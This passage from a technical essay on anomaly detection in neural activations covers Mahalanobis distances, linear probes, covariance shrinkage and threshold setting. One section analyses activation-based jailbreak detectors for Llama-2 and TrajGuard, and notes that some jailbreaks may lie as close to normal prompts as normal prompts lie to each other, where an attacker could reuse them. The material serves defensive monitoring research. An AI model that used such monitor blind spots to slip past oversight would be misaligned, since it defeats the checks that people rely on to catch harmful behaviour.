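where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along principal component $j$ and $m_j$ is the mean's coordinate along it. With 1,024 dimensions, a mean of zero and a variance of 1 in every direction, about 95% of lengths fall between 30.6 and 33.4. The band is wider when a few components hold most of the variance, so the safest comparison is with random vectors drawn from the fitted Gaussian.

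To test for a shared covariance, *Mahalanobis++* uses a deviation score. For each group, let

$$A_c=\Sigma^{-1/2}(\Sigma_c-\Sigma)\Sigma^{-1/2}.$$

After whitening, the group's variance along a unit direction $u$ differs from 1 by $u^{\top}A_cu$. The average squared difference over all directions is

$$\frac{2\operatorname{tr}(A_c^2)+(\operatorname{tr}A_c)^2}{d(d+2)},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Averaging this over the groups gives the score. It is 0 if the covariances match exactly. If half the groups had 50% more variance than the shared value in every direction and the other half had 50% less, it would be 0.25.

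Small groups inflate the score. With $n$ Gaussian examples per group, errors in estimating the covariances contribute about $2/(n-1)$ to it, so groups of 20 would score about 0.1 even if their true covariances were identical.

### Vector lengths in image classifiers

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein) used these checks to explain why the Mahalanobis distance works well on some image classifiers and badly on others. Its main example was SwinV2-B, a transformer that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The paper compared SwinV2-B with another image transformer, trained with a recipe called augreg. The anomalies were photographs from NINCO, a dataset that contains none of those classes.

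| | SwinV2-B | ViT-B16 with augreg |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 87.1% | 84.5% |
| Covariance deviation | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Covariance deviation after scaling | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Anomalies missed | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| Anomalies missed after scaling | 31.3% | 35.7% |

The last two rows show the share of anomalies that go undetected when the threshold flags 5% of normal images. Müller and Hein call this the false-positive rate because they count normal images as the positives.

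SwinV2-B classified images more accurately, but its activations matched the assumptions much less closely. The fitted Gaussians predicted that vector lengths would stay in a narrow band within each class. The actual lengths had heavy tails, and their averages differed widely between classes. Quantile plots also showed heavy tails. The augreg model's vector lengths varied roughly as a Gaussian would predict.

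In SwinV2-B, longer vectors received higher anomaly scores whether or not the image was an anomaly. To test this, Müller and Hein changed the lengths of the anomalies' vectors without changing their directions. The detector caught every anomaly when they doubled the lengths and missed every one when they halved them. It also classified a vector of zeros as normal.

This also explains why the detector misses some images that should be easy to detect. A plain black or single-coloured image produces small activations, so its vector is often short. On SwinV2-B, the detector missed more than 10% of the images in 10 of 17 tests with simple artificial patterns.

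The remedy is to divide each activation by its length, $\hat h=h/\lVert h\rVert$, both when estimating the centres and covariance and when testing new activations. With this change, SwinV2-B no longer failed any of the 17 tests. The normal images it wrongly flagged also came from 728 of the 1,000 classes instead of 634, which suggests that the shared covariance fitted the classes more evenly.

Scaling improved the plain Mahalanobis distance in 41 of 44 image models. The share of anomalies it missed, averaged over five sets of anomalies, fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Scaling also improved the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts a background distance, in 39 models, and its average share missed fell from 41.8% to 38.9%. After scaling, the plain distance missed fewer anomalies on average than the relative distance.

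Two of the three models that got worse had used augreg. Accuracy would not have identified them. A third model started from the same pretrained weights as the augreg model in the table but was fine-tuned with different settings. It was slightly more accurate but missed 69.8% of the NINCO anomalies before scaling.

The deviation score, which Müller and Hein give for 11 models, was more informative. All ten models that scored above 0.1 did better after scaling, and the one that scored 0.05 did worse. However, the score did not predict how well the unscaled distance worked. EVA02-B14 scored 0.21 but missed about as few anomalies as the augreg model, at just under 26% on average.

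These were all image classifiers. In a language model, scaling may mostly remove variation in the few coordinates with very large values. Scaling also erases any anomaly that changes only an activation's length. An engineer should compare the scaled and unscaled versions before choosing one.

### Detection without compact classes

A detector can work even when its assumption that classes share a covariance looks wrong. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, argue that classes should not share a covariance in a classifier's last activations. The classifier chooses a class by comparing directions, so the activations for each class tend to stretch outwards from the origin in a different direction.

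The distance rule was tested on a network trained to classify CIFAR-10 photographs, with pictures of house numbers as the anomalies. The usual version, with a centre for each class, had an AUROC of 0.939, and so did a single Gaussian fitted to all the classes together.

Kamoi and Kobayashi then split the 512 principal components into the 9 with the most variance and the other 503. The first 9 classified images with 94.1% accuracy, compared with only 20.5% for the other 503. But the other 503 were better at detecting anomalies, with an AUROC of 0.941 compared with 0.881 for the first 9. The detector worked mainly because the anomalies varied unusually in directions where normal images hardly vary, and these directions carried little information about the classes.

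In Ren and colleagues' tests on anomalies that resembled the normal images, using one centre per class worked much better than using a single centre for all classes. Compact classes therefore matter more when the anomalies are subtle.

### Neural collapse

There is reason to expect compact groups in a trained classifier, because the activations of each class tend to move towards a single point late in training. Papyan, Han and Donoho named this neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). They measured it in three types of network on seven datasets, as training continued to reduce the loss after the networks had stopped making errors on their training examples.

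Full collapse has four parts:

1. The activations in each class converge on the class centre, so $W$ approaches zero.
2. The class centres become equally far from their overall mean and equally spaced in angle around it. Three classes form an equilateral triangle.
3. The classifier's weights for each class line up with that class's centre.
4. The classifier simply picks the class with the nearest centre.

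The fourth part means the network itself comes to use a minimum-distance rule. A summary of Donoho's talk in the Simons Foundation's *Mathematics of Deep Learning Seminar* also links this geometry to better performance on new data and greater robustness.

If $C$ class means are equally spaced, the cosine of the angle between any two of them, after centring, should be $-1/(C-1)$. But Abrahao shows that the average cosine takes this value whenever the centred means have equal lengths, however they are arranged. This is because centred vectors sum to zero. A test for equal spacing therefore has to measure how much the individual cosines vary.

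Collapse is weaker on new inputs. In AIhub's interview *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), the researchers explain that it also occurs on test data, but much more slowly. A profile fitted to a classifier's training examples may therefore be too narrow for new normal inputs and cause false alarms. Fitting the profile to normal examples that the network did not train on avoids this.

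Collapse makes the normal groups compact, but a network may still place an anomalous input close to one of their centres.

### Language models have no fixed classes

A language model is a classifier in one sense, because it predicts the next token from a fixed vocabulary. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) treat these tokens as the classes and point out that language models meet none of the four conditions under which researchers usually expect collapse.

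| Condition | Situation in language models |
|---|---|
| At most one more class than the layer has dimensions | Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens, far more than its dimensions |
| The same number of examples in every class | In TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, tokens occur 16,000 times on average, with a standard deviation above 32,000 |
| Near-identical inputs belong to the same class | Over half the sequences in TinyStories open with "Once upon a time", but a comma follows in only three-quarters of these |
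| Training continues past zero error | Most models pass through their data only a few times |

Wu and Papyan trained small language models with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters on TinyStories. They found partial collapse, in which activations that led to the same next token varied less, relative to the distances between group centres, as the models grew and trained for longer. Models with more collapse also tended to predict new text better.

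Their measure makes the effect of size hard to judge. The standard version, for two classes with variances $\sigma_0^2$ and $\sigma_1^2$, is

$$\frac{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_1^2}{2\lVert\mu_1-\mu_0\rVert^2}.$$

Wu and Papyan divided this ratio a second time by the squared distance between the centres, to give more weight to pairs of tokens that are hard to tell apart. The result depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation divides it by four, although the groups are no more compact. Abrahao reports that a measure of this type created a false trend with model size in an earlier version of his work.

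Abrahao avoided the problem by using shares of the total variance. He recorded activations near the end of 14 language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and sorted them by next token. He then clustered the tokens into ten broad categories. In Pythia-6.9B, the largest model, 6.4% of the variance was between categories and 5.1% was between tokens in the same category. The other 88.5% was between different contexts that led to the same token. Treating each next token as a group gives a $B/W$ of only 0.13.

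Contexts accounted for 79–91% of the variance in 13 of the models, with no consistent trend with model size. The exception was GPT-2 XL, where they accounted for 69%, but its category centres lay almost along a single line.

Abrahao argues that this variation is information the model needs, not incomplete collapse. If the right word within a category depends on the context, the activations have to differ between contexts. He proves this for categories of two tokens. In the experiments, the token centres in a category were more spread out when the choice of token depended more on context. The correlation was 0.76 after he adjusted for the frequency and size of the categories.

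More training does not always make the groups tighter. In the Pythia models, the share of variance between categories peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand training steps, then fell to 5–7% by the middle of training. It later partly recovered in four of the six model sizes that Abrahao followed.

Engineers also usually care about groups other than next tokens, such as coding requests, medical questions or dishonest answers, and general pretraining gives the model no labels for these. Fine-tuning on labelled groups may make them more compact. This would help explain why, in Ren and colleagues' tests, the plain distance worked much better on BERT after fine-tuning.

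### Distances between normal prompts and jailbreaks

For safety, comparing normal with harmful behaviour is more relevant. *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations from the last block of Llama-2-7b-chat on 400 pairs of normal prompts and jailbreaks. The average correlation distance (1 minus the correlation between two activation vectors) was 0.167 ± 0.055 between normal prompts and 0.333 ± 0.053 between a normal prompt and a jailbreak.

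Although the second average is twice the first, the two groups' centres need not be far apart. Correlation distance equals half the squared Euclidean distance once each vector has had its own mean subtracted and been divided by its length. If $V_0$ and $V_1$ are the variances of the normal prompts and jailbreaks after this step, and $\Delta$ is the gap between their centres, the averages are

$$\text{normal to normal}=V_0,\qquad \text{normal to jailbreak}=\tfrac12\left(V_0+V_1+\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\right).$$

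From these figures, $V_0$ is therefore 0.167 and $V_1+\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ is about 0.50. Separating $V_1$ from $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ requires knowing the average distance between two jailbreaks, which equals $V_1$.

| Average distance between jailbreaks | Squared gap between centres | $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.6 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, the jailbreaks form a separate group as compact as the normal one. In the last case, they scatter widely around the same centre as the normal prompts, so a linear probe would have no difference in means to use. In all three cases, the jailbreaks' average squared distance from the normal centre is 0.50, three times that of normal prompts. The result is therefore more encouraging for a distance rule than for a probe.

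Averages can also hide the jailbreaks that are hardest to detect by distance. Suppose one jailbreak in twenty were as close to normal prompts as normal prompts are to each other. If the rest had an average distance of 0.342 from normal prompts, the overall average would still be 0.333. An attacker who discovered this kind of jailbreak could use it every time. Jailbreaks may also differ from normal prompts in length and style, since many contain role-play templates or strings of odd characters, and the averages do not separate the effects of these differences from those of harmful intent.

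Zhou and colleagues' detector is a small neural network trained on labelled normal and abnormal examples, not a distance rule. It averaged 97% accuracy on jailbreaks. When detecting false answers, the stronger version was nearly always right on two datasets that supplied background information with each question. On TruthfulQA, which supplied none, it was 68% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhou and colleagues suggest that false answers stood out when they contradicted the information supplied. Clear separation on those two datasets is therefore weak evidence that a model's activations differ between true and false answers when the prompt contains nothing to check the answers against.

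## What high dimension does to distances and directions

Even if activations form perfect Gaussian groups, anomalies are harder to detect in thousands of dimensions than in two or three. An anomaly may move an activation in only a few directions, while a distance adds up random variation in all of them. The engineer also has to estimate that variation from limited examples, and the estimate can be badly wrong in some directions.

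### Distances concentrate

Suppose normal activations have $d$ independent Gaussian coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Each squared coordinate has mean 1 and variance 2, so the squared distance from the centre has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$. In a 4,096-dimensional layer, these are 4,096 and about 90. Taking the square root of the squared distance shows that about 95% of normal activations lie between 62.6 and 65.4 from the centre, and practically none lie near it.

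Distances between examples concentrate too. Two normal activations are typically 90.5 apart, and the nearest of 1,000 stored examples is typically 87.7 away, 3% closer than the average one. Real activations have more structure, so the distances between them vary more, but this calculation shows why a nearest-neighbour score can have little contrast.

Shifting an anomaly's mean by $\Delta$ adds $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ to its average squared distance, which must be detected against noise that grows with $d$. Archimbaud, Nordhausen and Ruiz-Gazen (2016) prove in *ICS for Multivariate Outlier Detection with Application to Quality Control* that when outliers differ from normal data in only a few dimensions, the average gap between the squared distances of an outlier and a normal point stays fixed as dimensions are added, while the standard deviation of the gap grows like $2\sqrt d$. In their simulation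 of 1,000 points, the 20 outliers became harder to separate as the number of dimensions rose from 6 to 25 and then 50.

A better estimate of the covariance would not remove this problem. *Detection of cybersecurity attacks through analysis of web browsing activities* (2021) finds that adding up irrelevant variables can mask an outlier even in a simulation where the Mahalanobis distance uses the true mean and covariance.

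### A distance rule and a probe on the same anomaly

An idealised calculation shows how much an engineer could gain by knowing the direction in which anomalies differ from normal activations. The layer has 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a variance of 1, and the anomalies have the same spread as the normal activations. If $S$, the squared distance between the group centres divided by the total variance, is 0.01, the centres are 6.4 apart.

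The distance rule in this example uses the exact normal centre and covariance. The anomalies' squared distances are 41 higher on average, but the difference between the squared distances of a random anomaly and a random normal activation has a standard deviation of about 129. The AUROC is therefore $\Phi(41/129)$, or about 0.63. A probe along the correct direction is unaffected by variation in the other 4,095 dimensions. The groups are 6.4 standard deviations apart along that direction, so the probe's AUROC is about 1.0.

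With $S=0.1$, the centres are about 20 apart and the distance rule reaches 0.999. A distance rule can therefore work well in thousands of dimensions, but it needs a larger shift.

Extra dimensions can help or hurt, depending on whether they contain any of the shift. The table gives the distance rule's AUROC for a shift fixed at 6.4 and for a shift that grows with the layer so that $S$ stays at 0.01.

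| Dimensions | Shift fixed at 6.4 | $S$ fixed at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| 512 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| 4,096 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 32,768 | 0.54 | 0.82 |

The first case matches Archimbaud and colleagues' theorem. The second resembles the assumption in *DOD* (Lee and Jeon, 2025) that the average squared shift per coordinate does not shrink to zero as dimensions are added. Under that assumption, Lee and Jeon prove that outliers eventually separate completely from other points. Their method compares each point's distances to all the others with the typical pattern of distances, so it needs no covariance matrix.

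In practice, a probe has to estimate its direction. With $m$ labelled examples per group, each coordinate of the difference of means has an error with variance $2/m$. The errors in 4,096 coordinates add up, and the estimated direction has a cosine similarity with the true one of about

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2+2d/m}}.$$

The probe's AUROC is then about $\Phi(\lVert\Delta\rVert\cos\theta/\sqrt2)$. The last column below assumes that the engineer has enough normal examples to know their centre exactly and needs to estimate only the anomalies' centre.

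| Labelled examples per group | Cosine similarity | AUROC | AUROC with exact normal centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.995 | 0.999 |

The probe does no better than the distance rule with one example of each kind, but it does much better with ten, even though its direction is still 77 degrees from the correct one. Most of the error is in directions unrelated to the anomaly, so it adds noise to the score without cancelling the signal. The last column also fits Tyagi and Heimersheim's finding that extra normal examples help most when anomalies are scarce.

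### When the variances are unequal

In real layers, some principal components have far more variance than others. A common measure of how evenly they share it is the participation ratio,

$$D=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along component $j$. It equals $d$ if all the variances are the same and 1 if a single component has all the variance. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) uses it to measure the effective dimension of language models' representations. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a softer count of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues, which are these variances.

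For Euclidean distance and a small shift, the AUROC is approximately $\Phi(S\sqrt D/2)$. With $D=4{,}096$ and $S=0.01$, this gives the 0.63 calculated above. If $D$ is 100, the AUROC falls to 0.52, and raising $S$ to 0.1 brings it only to 0.69. If the shift is spread evenly over all directions, the difference-of-means probe's AUROCs with 1, 10 and 100 examples per group also fall, to about 0.52, 0.56 and 0.69, because a few high-variance components dominate the errors in the estimated direction and the noise in the scores.

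*Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) applies a theory of learning from few examples that depends on similar quantities. In that theory, a classifier makes fewer errors when the centres are further apart, when the participation ratio is higher, and when the groups vary less along the line between their centres. *When predict can also explain* (2024) works through a case in which the irrelevant noise does not overlap with the signal. In that case, the error falls towards zero as the number of examples grows, however strong the noise is.

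Measuring the participation ratio takes many examples, because the value measured from $n$ examples cannot exceed $n-1$. With 1,000 examples, a layer with a true participation ratio of 4,096 would appear to have one of about 800.

The Mahalanobis distance and LDA divide by the variance in each direction, so they depend on the size of the shift relative to that variance. Suppose the shift of 6.4 lies along a single component and the engineer knows the covariance exactly.

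| Variance of that component | Mahalanobis distance, AUROC | LDA, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

All three cases can have the same $S$ if their total variance is the same. Near-perfect detection is therefore possible even when $S$ is low, but knowing the right direction does not guarantee it.

### Errors in the covariance

So far, the Mahalanobis distance has used the true covariance. An engineer has only an estimate from $n$ normal examples, and inverting it introduces a bias. Hartlap, Simon and Schneider (2006), in *Why your model parameter confidences might be too optimistic*, describe this bias in the statistics that astronomers use to fit models. For Gaussian data, the inverse is too large on average by a factor of

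$$\frac{n-1}{n-d-2}.$$

The problem does not show up in the examples used to estimate the covariance. According to *High dimensionality* (Pires and Branco, 2019), their average squared distance is $(n-1)d/n$ for any distribution when $d$ is at most $n-1$. In a 4,096-dimensional layer, that is almost exactly 4,096. New normal examples lie further out. The last column gives the AUROC of a distance rule in the idealised example with $S=0.1$, where the exact covariance gives 0.999.

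| Normal examples | Average squared distance of a new normal example | Ratio to training examples | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 22,700 | 5.5 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 6,940 | 1.7 | 0.990 |
| 20,000 | 5,150 | 1.3 | 0.997 |
| 50,000 | 4,460 | 1.1 | 0.998 |

This happens because sample variances along the principal components spread out even when the true variances are equal. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, the sample variances from $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions range from about $(1-\sqrt{d/n})^2$ to $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2$. For 5,000 examples, that is from 0.009 to 3.6. The smallest sample variances are in directions where the training examples happened to vary little. A new example varies by the usual amount in those directions, so dividing by 0.009 multiplies its contribution to the squared distance by more than 100.

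Pires and Branco also show that no example in a training set of $n$ examples can have a squared distance above $(n-1)^2/n$. With 5,000 examples, this limit is 4,998, less than a quarter of the average squared distance for new normal examples. A threshold based on the training distances would therefore flag practically every new input, so the engineer has to set it with held-out data.

Hartlap and colleagues remove the bias by multiplying the inverse by $(n-d-2)/(n-1)$. This corrects the average distance, but it cannot improve the AUROC because it multiplies every score by the same number. *Denoising clustering covariance matrices with Rotational Invariant Estimators* (2026), also from astronomy, distinguishes this bias from the random errors that remain after the correction. Those errors lower the AUROC in the table.

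LDA uses the same inverse. In the example with $S=0.01$, estimating the covariance from 5,000 examples lowers LDA's AUROC from about 1.0 to 0.97, even with the correct group centres. The difference of means needs no inverse, which gives it an advantage when normal examples are limited and the variances are not too unequal.

### More dimensions than examples

Once their mean is subtracted, $n$ examples span at most $n-1$ dimensions. If there are no more examples than dimensions, the sample variance is therefore zero in some direction, and the covariance matrix has no inverse. A common workaround is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the nonzero variances and gives directions with zero variance a weight of zero.

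Pires and Branco proved that this puts every training example at a distance of $(n-1)/\sqrt n$ from the centre and $\sqrt{2(n-1)}$ from every other example, as long as the data contain no exact redundancies. With 1,000 examples, these distances are 31.6 and 44.7, whatever the data. Three points, for instance, always form the same equilateral triangle. A badly corrupted example gets the same score as the rest, so inspecting the highest-scoring examples won't reveal contamination.

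The pseudo-inverse also ignores any part of a new activation outside the span of the training examples. With 1,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, it ignores 3,097 dimensions. The normal examples never varied in these directions, so a large deviation there ought to be suspicious. Hartlap and colleagues strongly advise against the pseudo-inverse in this situation because its bias depends on the true covariance, so there is no simple way to correct it.

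Plots can mislead too. Pires and Branco prove that $n$ data points in at least $n-1$ dimensions can be made to look like any two-dimensional arrangement of $n$ points by choosing the right projection. They demonstrate this with 400 photographs of faces, each with 10,304 pixels. A plot that shows a probe perfectly separating its training examples is therefore no evidence that the probe has found a real difference.

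They also tested five outlier detectors on simulated Gaussian data that resembled measurements of 2,000 genes. Each detector should have flagged 2.5% of normal samples, or one in a group of 40, but the median numbers flagged were 2, 2, 4, 12 and 17. An engineer can make a similar check by generating Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance as the activations, fitting the detector to part of it and counting false alarms on the rest.

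In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa, whose activations have 768 dimensions, to classify requests to a virtual assistant, using five examples of each type. They then tested how well the Mahalanobis distance detected requests of other types. The AUROC rose from 0.850 when they estimated the covariance from the same 60 examples to 0.989 when they estimated it from about 30,000, still using only 60 for fine-tuning.

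Most of this gain came within the first 400 examples, which is still fewer than 768. This is probably because most of the variation in a fine-tuned classifier's activations lies in a few directions. The idealised calculation assumes that every direction varies equally, so it tends to overestimate how many examples such a model needs.

### Shrinkage and diagonal covariances

The usual remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the sample covariance $\hat\Sigma$ with a matrix that has the same average variance but no structure:

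$$\Sigma_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\hat\Sigma+\alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}\hat\Sigma}{d}\,I.$$

Here $\operatorname{tr}\hat\Sigma/d$ is the average variance per dimension, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The principal components stay the same, but each variance moves towards the average. If the average is 1 and $\alpha=0.1$, a sample variance of 100 becomes 90.1 and a sample variance of 0 becomes 0.1. The matrix then has an inverse, and no component gets a very large weight.

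Ledoit and Wolf's method sets $\alpha$ from the data to minimise the expected squared error of the estimated covariance matrix. It shrinks the estimate more when there are fewer examples. For Gaussian data in 4,096 dimensions with a participation ratio of 100, the best $\alpha$ is about 0.09 with 1,000 examples and 0.02 with 5,000.

Talur and colleagues compared these remedies with five examples of each type of request. The table shows the AUROCs. The shrinkage column uses $\alpha=0.1$, and Ledoit and Wolf's choice of $\alpha$ gave AUROCs within 0.001 of these.

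| Dataset | Examples for the covariance | Pseudo-inverse | Diagonal | Shrinkage | Highest class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad types | 15 | 0.714 | 0.948 | 0.949 | 0.930 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 0.766 | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.893 |
| ROSTD | 60 | 0.851 | 0.939 | 0.944 | 0.921 |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.948 | 0.941 |

The distance did much worse than the classifier's highest class probability on three of the four datasets when computed with the pseudo-inverse, but slightly better on all four with shrinkage. The benefit of shrinkage disappeared with enough data. On CLINC150 with ten examples per type, or 1,500 in all, the ordinary covariance and shrinkage both scored 0.961.

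A diagonal covariance did almost as well as shrinkage in these tests, even though it ignores correlations. But with about 15,000 token vectors, Li and colleagues' full covariance was clearly more accurate. A diagonal covariance is therefore sensible with dozens or hundreds of examples, but with tens of thousands it discards useful information about correlations.

Shrinkage can hide anomalies in directions where normal activations truly vary little. Suppose a component has a true variance of 0.001 and the average variance across components is 1. A deviation of 0.3 along that component is 9.5 standard deviations. Shrinkage with $\alpha=0.1$ raises the variance to about 0.1, which makes the same deviation less than one standard deviation.

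Coordinates with very large values make this worse. If one of 4,096 coordinates has a variance of a million and the others have a variance of 1, the average variance is about 245. Even $\alpha=0.1$ would then add about 25 to every variance, far more than the original variance of all but one coordinate. Scaling each coordinate first prevents this. *CLASP* (2026), a detector for unusual images in models that process both images and text, scales each coordinate, applies Ledoit and Wolf's shrinkage, adds a small constant to the diagonal for numerical stability, and uses the squared Mahalanobis distance as its score.

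### Correcting each variance separately

Ordinary shrinkage applies the same formula to every component, and Ledoit and Wolf's criterion measures error in the covariance rather than in its inverse. Gavish, Talmon and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Recovery of Mahalanobis Distance in High Dimension*, derive a correction for the inverse. They assume that the data consist of a signal in a few directions plus independent noise of equal variance in every direction, and they aim to recover the Mahalanobis distance that the signal alone would give.

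Let the noise variance be 1 and let $\beta=d/n$, with $\beta$ at most 1. In large samples, a signal component with variance $\ell$ greater than $\sqrt\beta$ produces a sample variance of

$$\lambda=1+\ell+\beta+\frac{\beta}{\ell}.$$

The method solves this equation for $\ell$ and weights the component by $1/\ell$. If $\lambda$ is at most $(1+\sqrt\beta)^2$, noise alone could have produced it, so the component gets a weight of zero.

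With 16,384 examples in 4,096 dimensions, $\beta$ is 0.25. Noise alone produces sample variances between 0.25 and 2.25. A signal with a variance of 1 produces a sample variance of 2.5, and the formula recovers exactly 1 from it. The classical method would subtract the noise variance and get 1.5. It would also treat a pure-noise component with a sample variance of 1.1 as a signal with a variance of 0.1, and give it a weight of 10.

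Gavish and colleagues tested the method on points from a curved surface in 100 dimensions with added noise. With 1,000 examples and the least noise, it reduced the error in the distance by a factor of 24 at one test point and 42 at another. With 100 examples and the most noise, it reduced the error at the second point by only a quarter. No correction of this kind can recover a signal with a variance below $\sqrt\beta$, because the noise hides it.

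The method suits an engineer who cares only about the signal, but it assumes that the remaining components contain only noise. A network's activations have no measurement noise in the usual sense, so small components may contain real structure, and an anomaly confined to them would not change the score.

### Heavy tails and contaminated examples

All the methods above start from the sample covariance, which a few extreme examples can distort. *Robust Shrinkage Estimation of High-dimensional Covariance Matrices* (Chen, Wiesel and Hero, 2010) combines shrinkage with an older method that uses only the direction of each example.

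1. Subtract the mean and divide each example by its length, giving $s_i$.
2. Start with the identity matrix as the estimate $\Sigma$.
3. Compute a weighted covariance that gives less weight to examples that are unusual under the current estimate, and shrink it:

$$\Sigma_{\text{new}}=(1-\rho)\,\frac dn\sum_i\frac{s_is_i^{\top}}{s_i^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}s_i}+\rho I.$$

4. Rescale the result so that its average variance is 1, and repeat step 3 until the estimate stops changing.

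For any $\rho$ between 0 and 1, this converges to a unique answer, even with fewer examples than dimensions. Chen and colleagues also give a formula for choosing $\rho$. In simulations with 100 dimensions and heavy-tailed data, the method was much more accurate than Ledoit and Wolf's, and lost very little accuracy on Gaussian data. They then used the method to detect people walking through a laboratory from disturbances in 182 radio signals. The signals had heavy tails, and the robust covariance detected the activity better.

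The method takes more work than a running covariance because the engineer has to store the activations and invert a matrix in every round. For 4,096 dimensions, each inversion takes tens of billions of operations. The result also doesn't measure the overall scale of the activations.

The minimum covariance determinant protects against contamination in another way, by searching for a subset of at least half the examples whose covariance has the smallest determinant, which tends to exclude outliers. The subset must contain more examples than there are dimensions, so a detector that keeps only half the examples from a 4,096-dimensional layer needs more than 8,192 examples in total. In Archimbaud and colleagues' simulation, the robust distance based on this method still became less effective as dimensions were added, because it also adds up variation in irrelevant directions.

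### Whether to discard small components

Projecting activations onto the leading principal components reduces the noise in the distance and the number of examples needed. With 5,000 training examples and 100 components instead of 4,096, the squared distance of a new normal activation is only about 1.02 times that of a training example. *TrajGuard*, the jailbreak detector that monitors eight layers, uses this projection before fitting one Gaussian to harmless activations and another to malicious ones, and also applies shrinkage.

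The danger is that the anomaly may lie in what the projection removes. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this with what they call a partial Mahalanobis distance, which adds up the usual terms over a chosen set of components $A$:

$$\sum_{j\in A}\frac{l_j^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

In one network trained on CIFAR-10, the first nine of 512 components explained about 70% of the variance. The other 503 barely helped classification, but a distance computed from them alone detected images of house numbers as anomalies as well as the distance computed from all 512 did.

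| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All 512 components | 0.9392 |
| Components 10 to 512 | 0.9405 |
| Components 1 to 9 | 0.8809 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.8933 |

Removing the first nine components barely changes the score, partly because every component contributes equally to a normal activation's average squared distance. The 503 smaller components therefore account for 98% of that distance.

Kamoi and Kobayashi's marginal distance, which uses a single Gaussian for all the classes, scored 0.9394 with components 10 to 512, so neither the leading components nor the class centres were necessary here. The class centres mattered more for some adversarial images. In a network trained on CIFAR-100, the version with class centres detected one type of attack with an AUROC of 0.853, compared with 0.735 for the marginal distance. Leaving out the first nine components did not change the marginal distance's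 score on that attack.

These results are evidence against choosing components by how much variance they explain or how well they classify. *Heuristic Hyperparameter Choice for Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) goes further and keeps only the components with the least variance, on the grounds that defects in images are often subtle. But in Ren and colleagues' tests on anomalies that resembled the normal images, keeping only the leading components improved detection.

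The amount of data also matters. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, nearly 100 for each of the 512 dimensions, so Kamoi and Kobayashi could estimate even the small variances well. A 4,096-dimensional layer would need about 400,000 activations for the same ratio. With 5,000, the smallest sample variances are mostly due to chance, and keeping those components without shrinkage adds a lot of noise.

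Outliers already present in the data can help to choose the components. Archimbaud and colleagues compare the ordinary covariance matrix with a second matrix that gives more weight to distant points, and keep the directions in which the two differ most, because a small cluster of outliers tends to produce such a difference. The method needs more examples than dimensions, and it cannot find a direction for an anomaly that has not yet occurred.

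An engineer who has no example anomalies to show which components matter can score the leading components and the rest separately. Suppose an anomaly adds 41 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, as in the idealised example, and the engineer splits the 4,096 components into the first 100 and the other 3,996. If the shift lies in the first 100, the score for those components has an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.63 for the full distance. If it lies in the other 3,996, the score for those components still has an AUROC of 0.63. Raising an alarm when either score is high would catch many more of the anomalies that lie in the first 100 components, although the engineer would need slightly higher thresholds to keep the total number of false alarms the same.

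## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

A detector's threshold sets its false-positive rate. When anomalies are rare, even a low rate can produce a hundred false alarms for every true alarm.

### Taking a quantile of held-out scores

The standard procedure uses three separate sets of normal examples.

1. Fit the distance rule or probe on the first set.
2. Score the second set, which played no part in the fitting. To tolerate a false-positive rate of $\alpha$, set the threshold at the $1-\alpha$ quantile of these scores.
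3. Score the third set, which should come from a different source, and count how many examples exceed the threshold.

Related examples, such as messages from one conversation, should stay in the same set. Otherwise the second set is only partly new to the detector.

An engineer with few examples can fit the detector on four-fifths of them, score the remaining fifth, and repeat with a different fifth each time until every example has a score. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) uses this method to set a strict threshold for a probe, at the 99th percentile of the clean examples' scores. The method is risky for a Mahalanobis distance in high dimensions, where the distances depend heavily on the number of examples used to estimate the covariance. In a 4,096-dimensional layer with 10,000 examples, each round estimates the covariance from 8,000, and new normal examples have an average squared distance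 of about 8,400. A final fit on all 10,000 lowers that average to about 6,900, so a threshold set from the held-out scores would be much too high.

### Why the chi-square threshold fails

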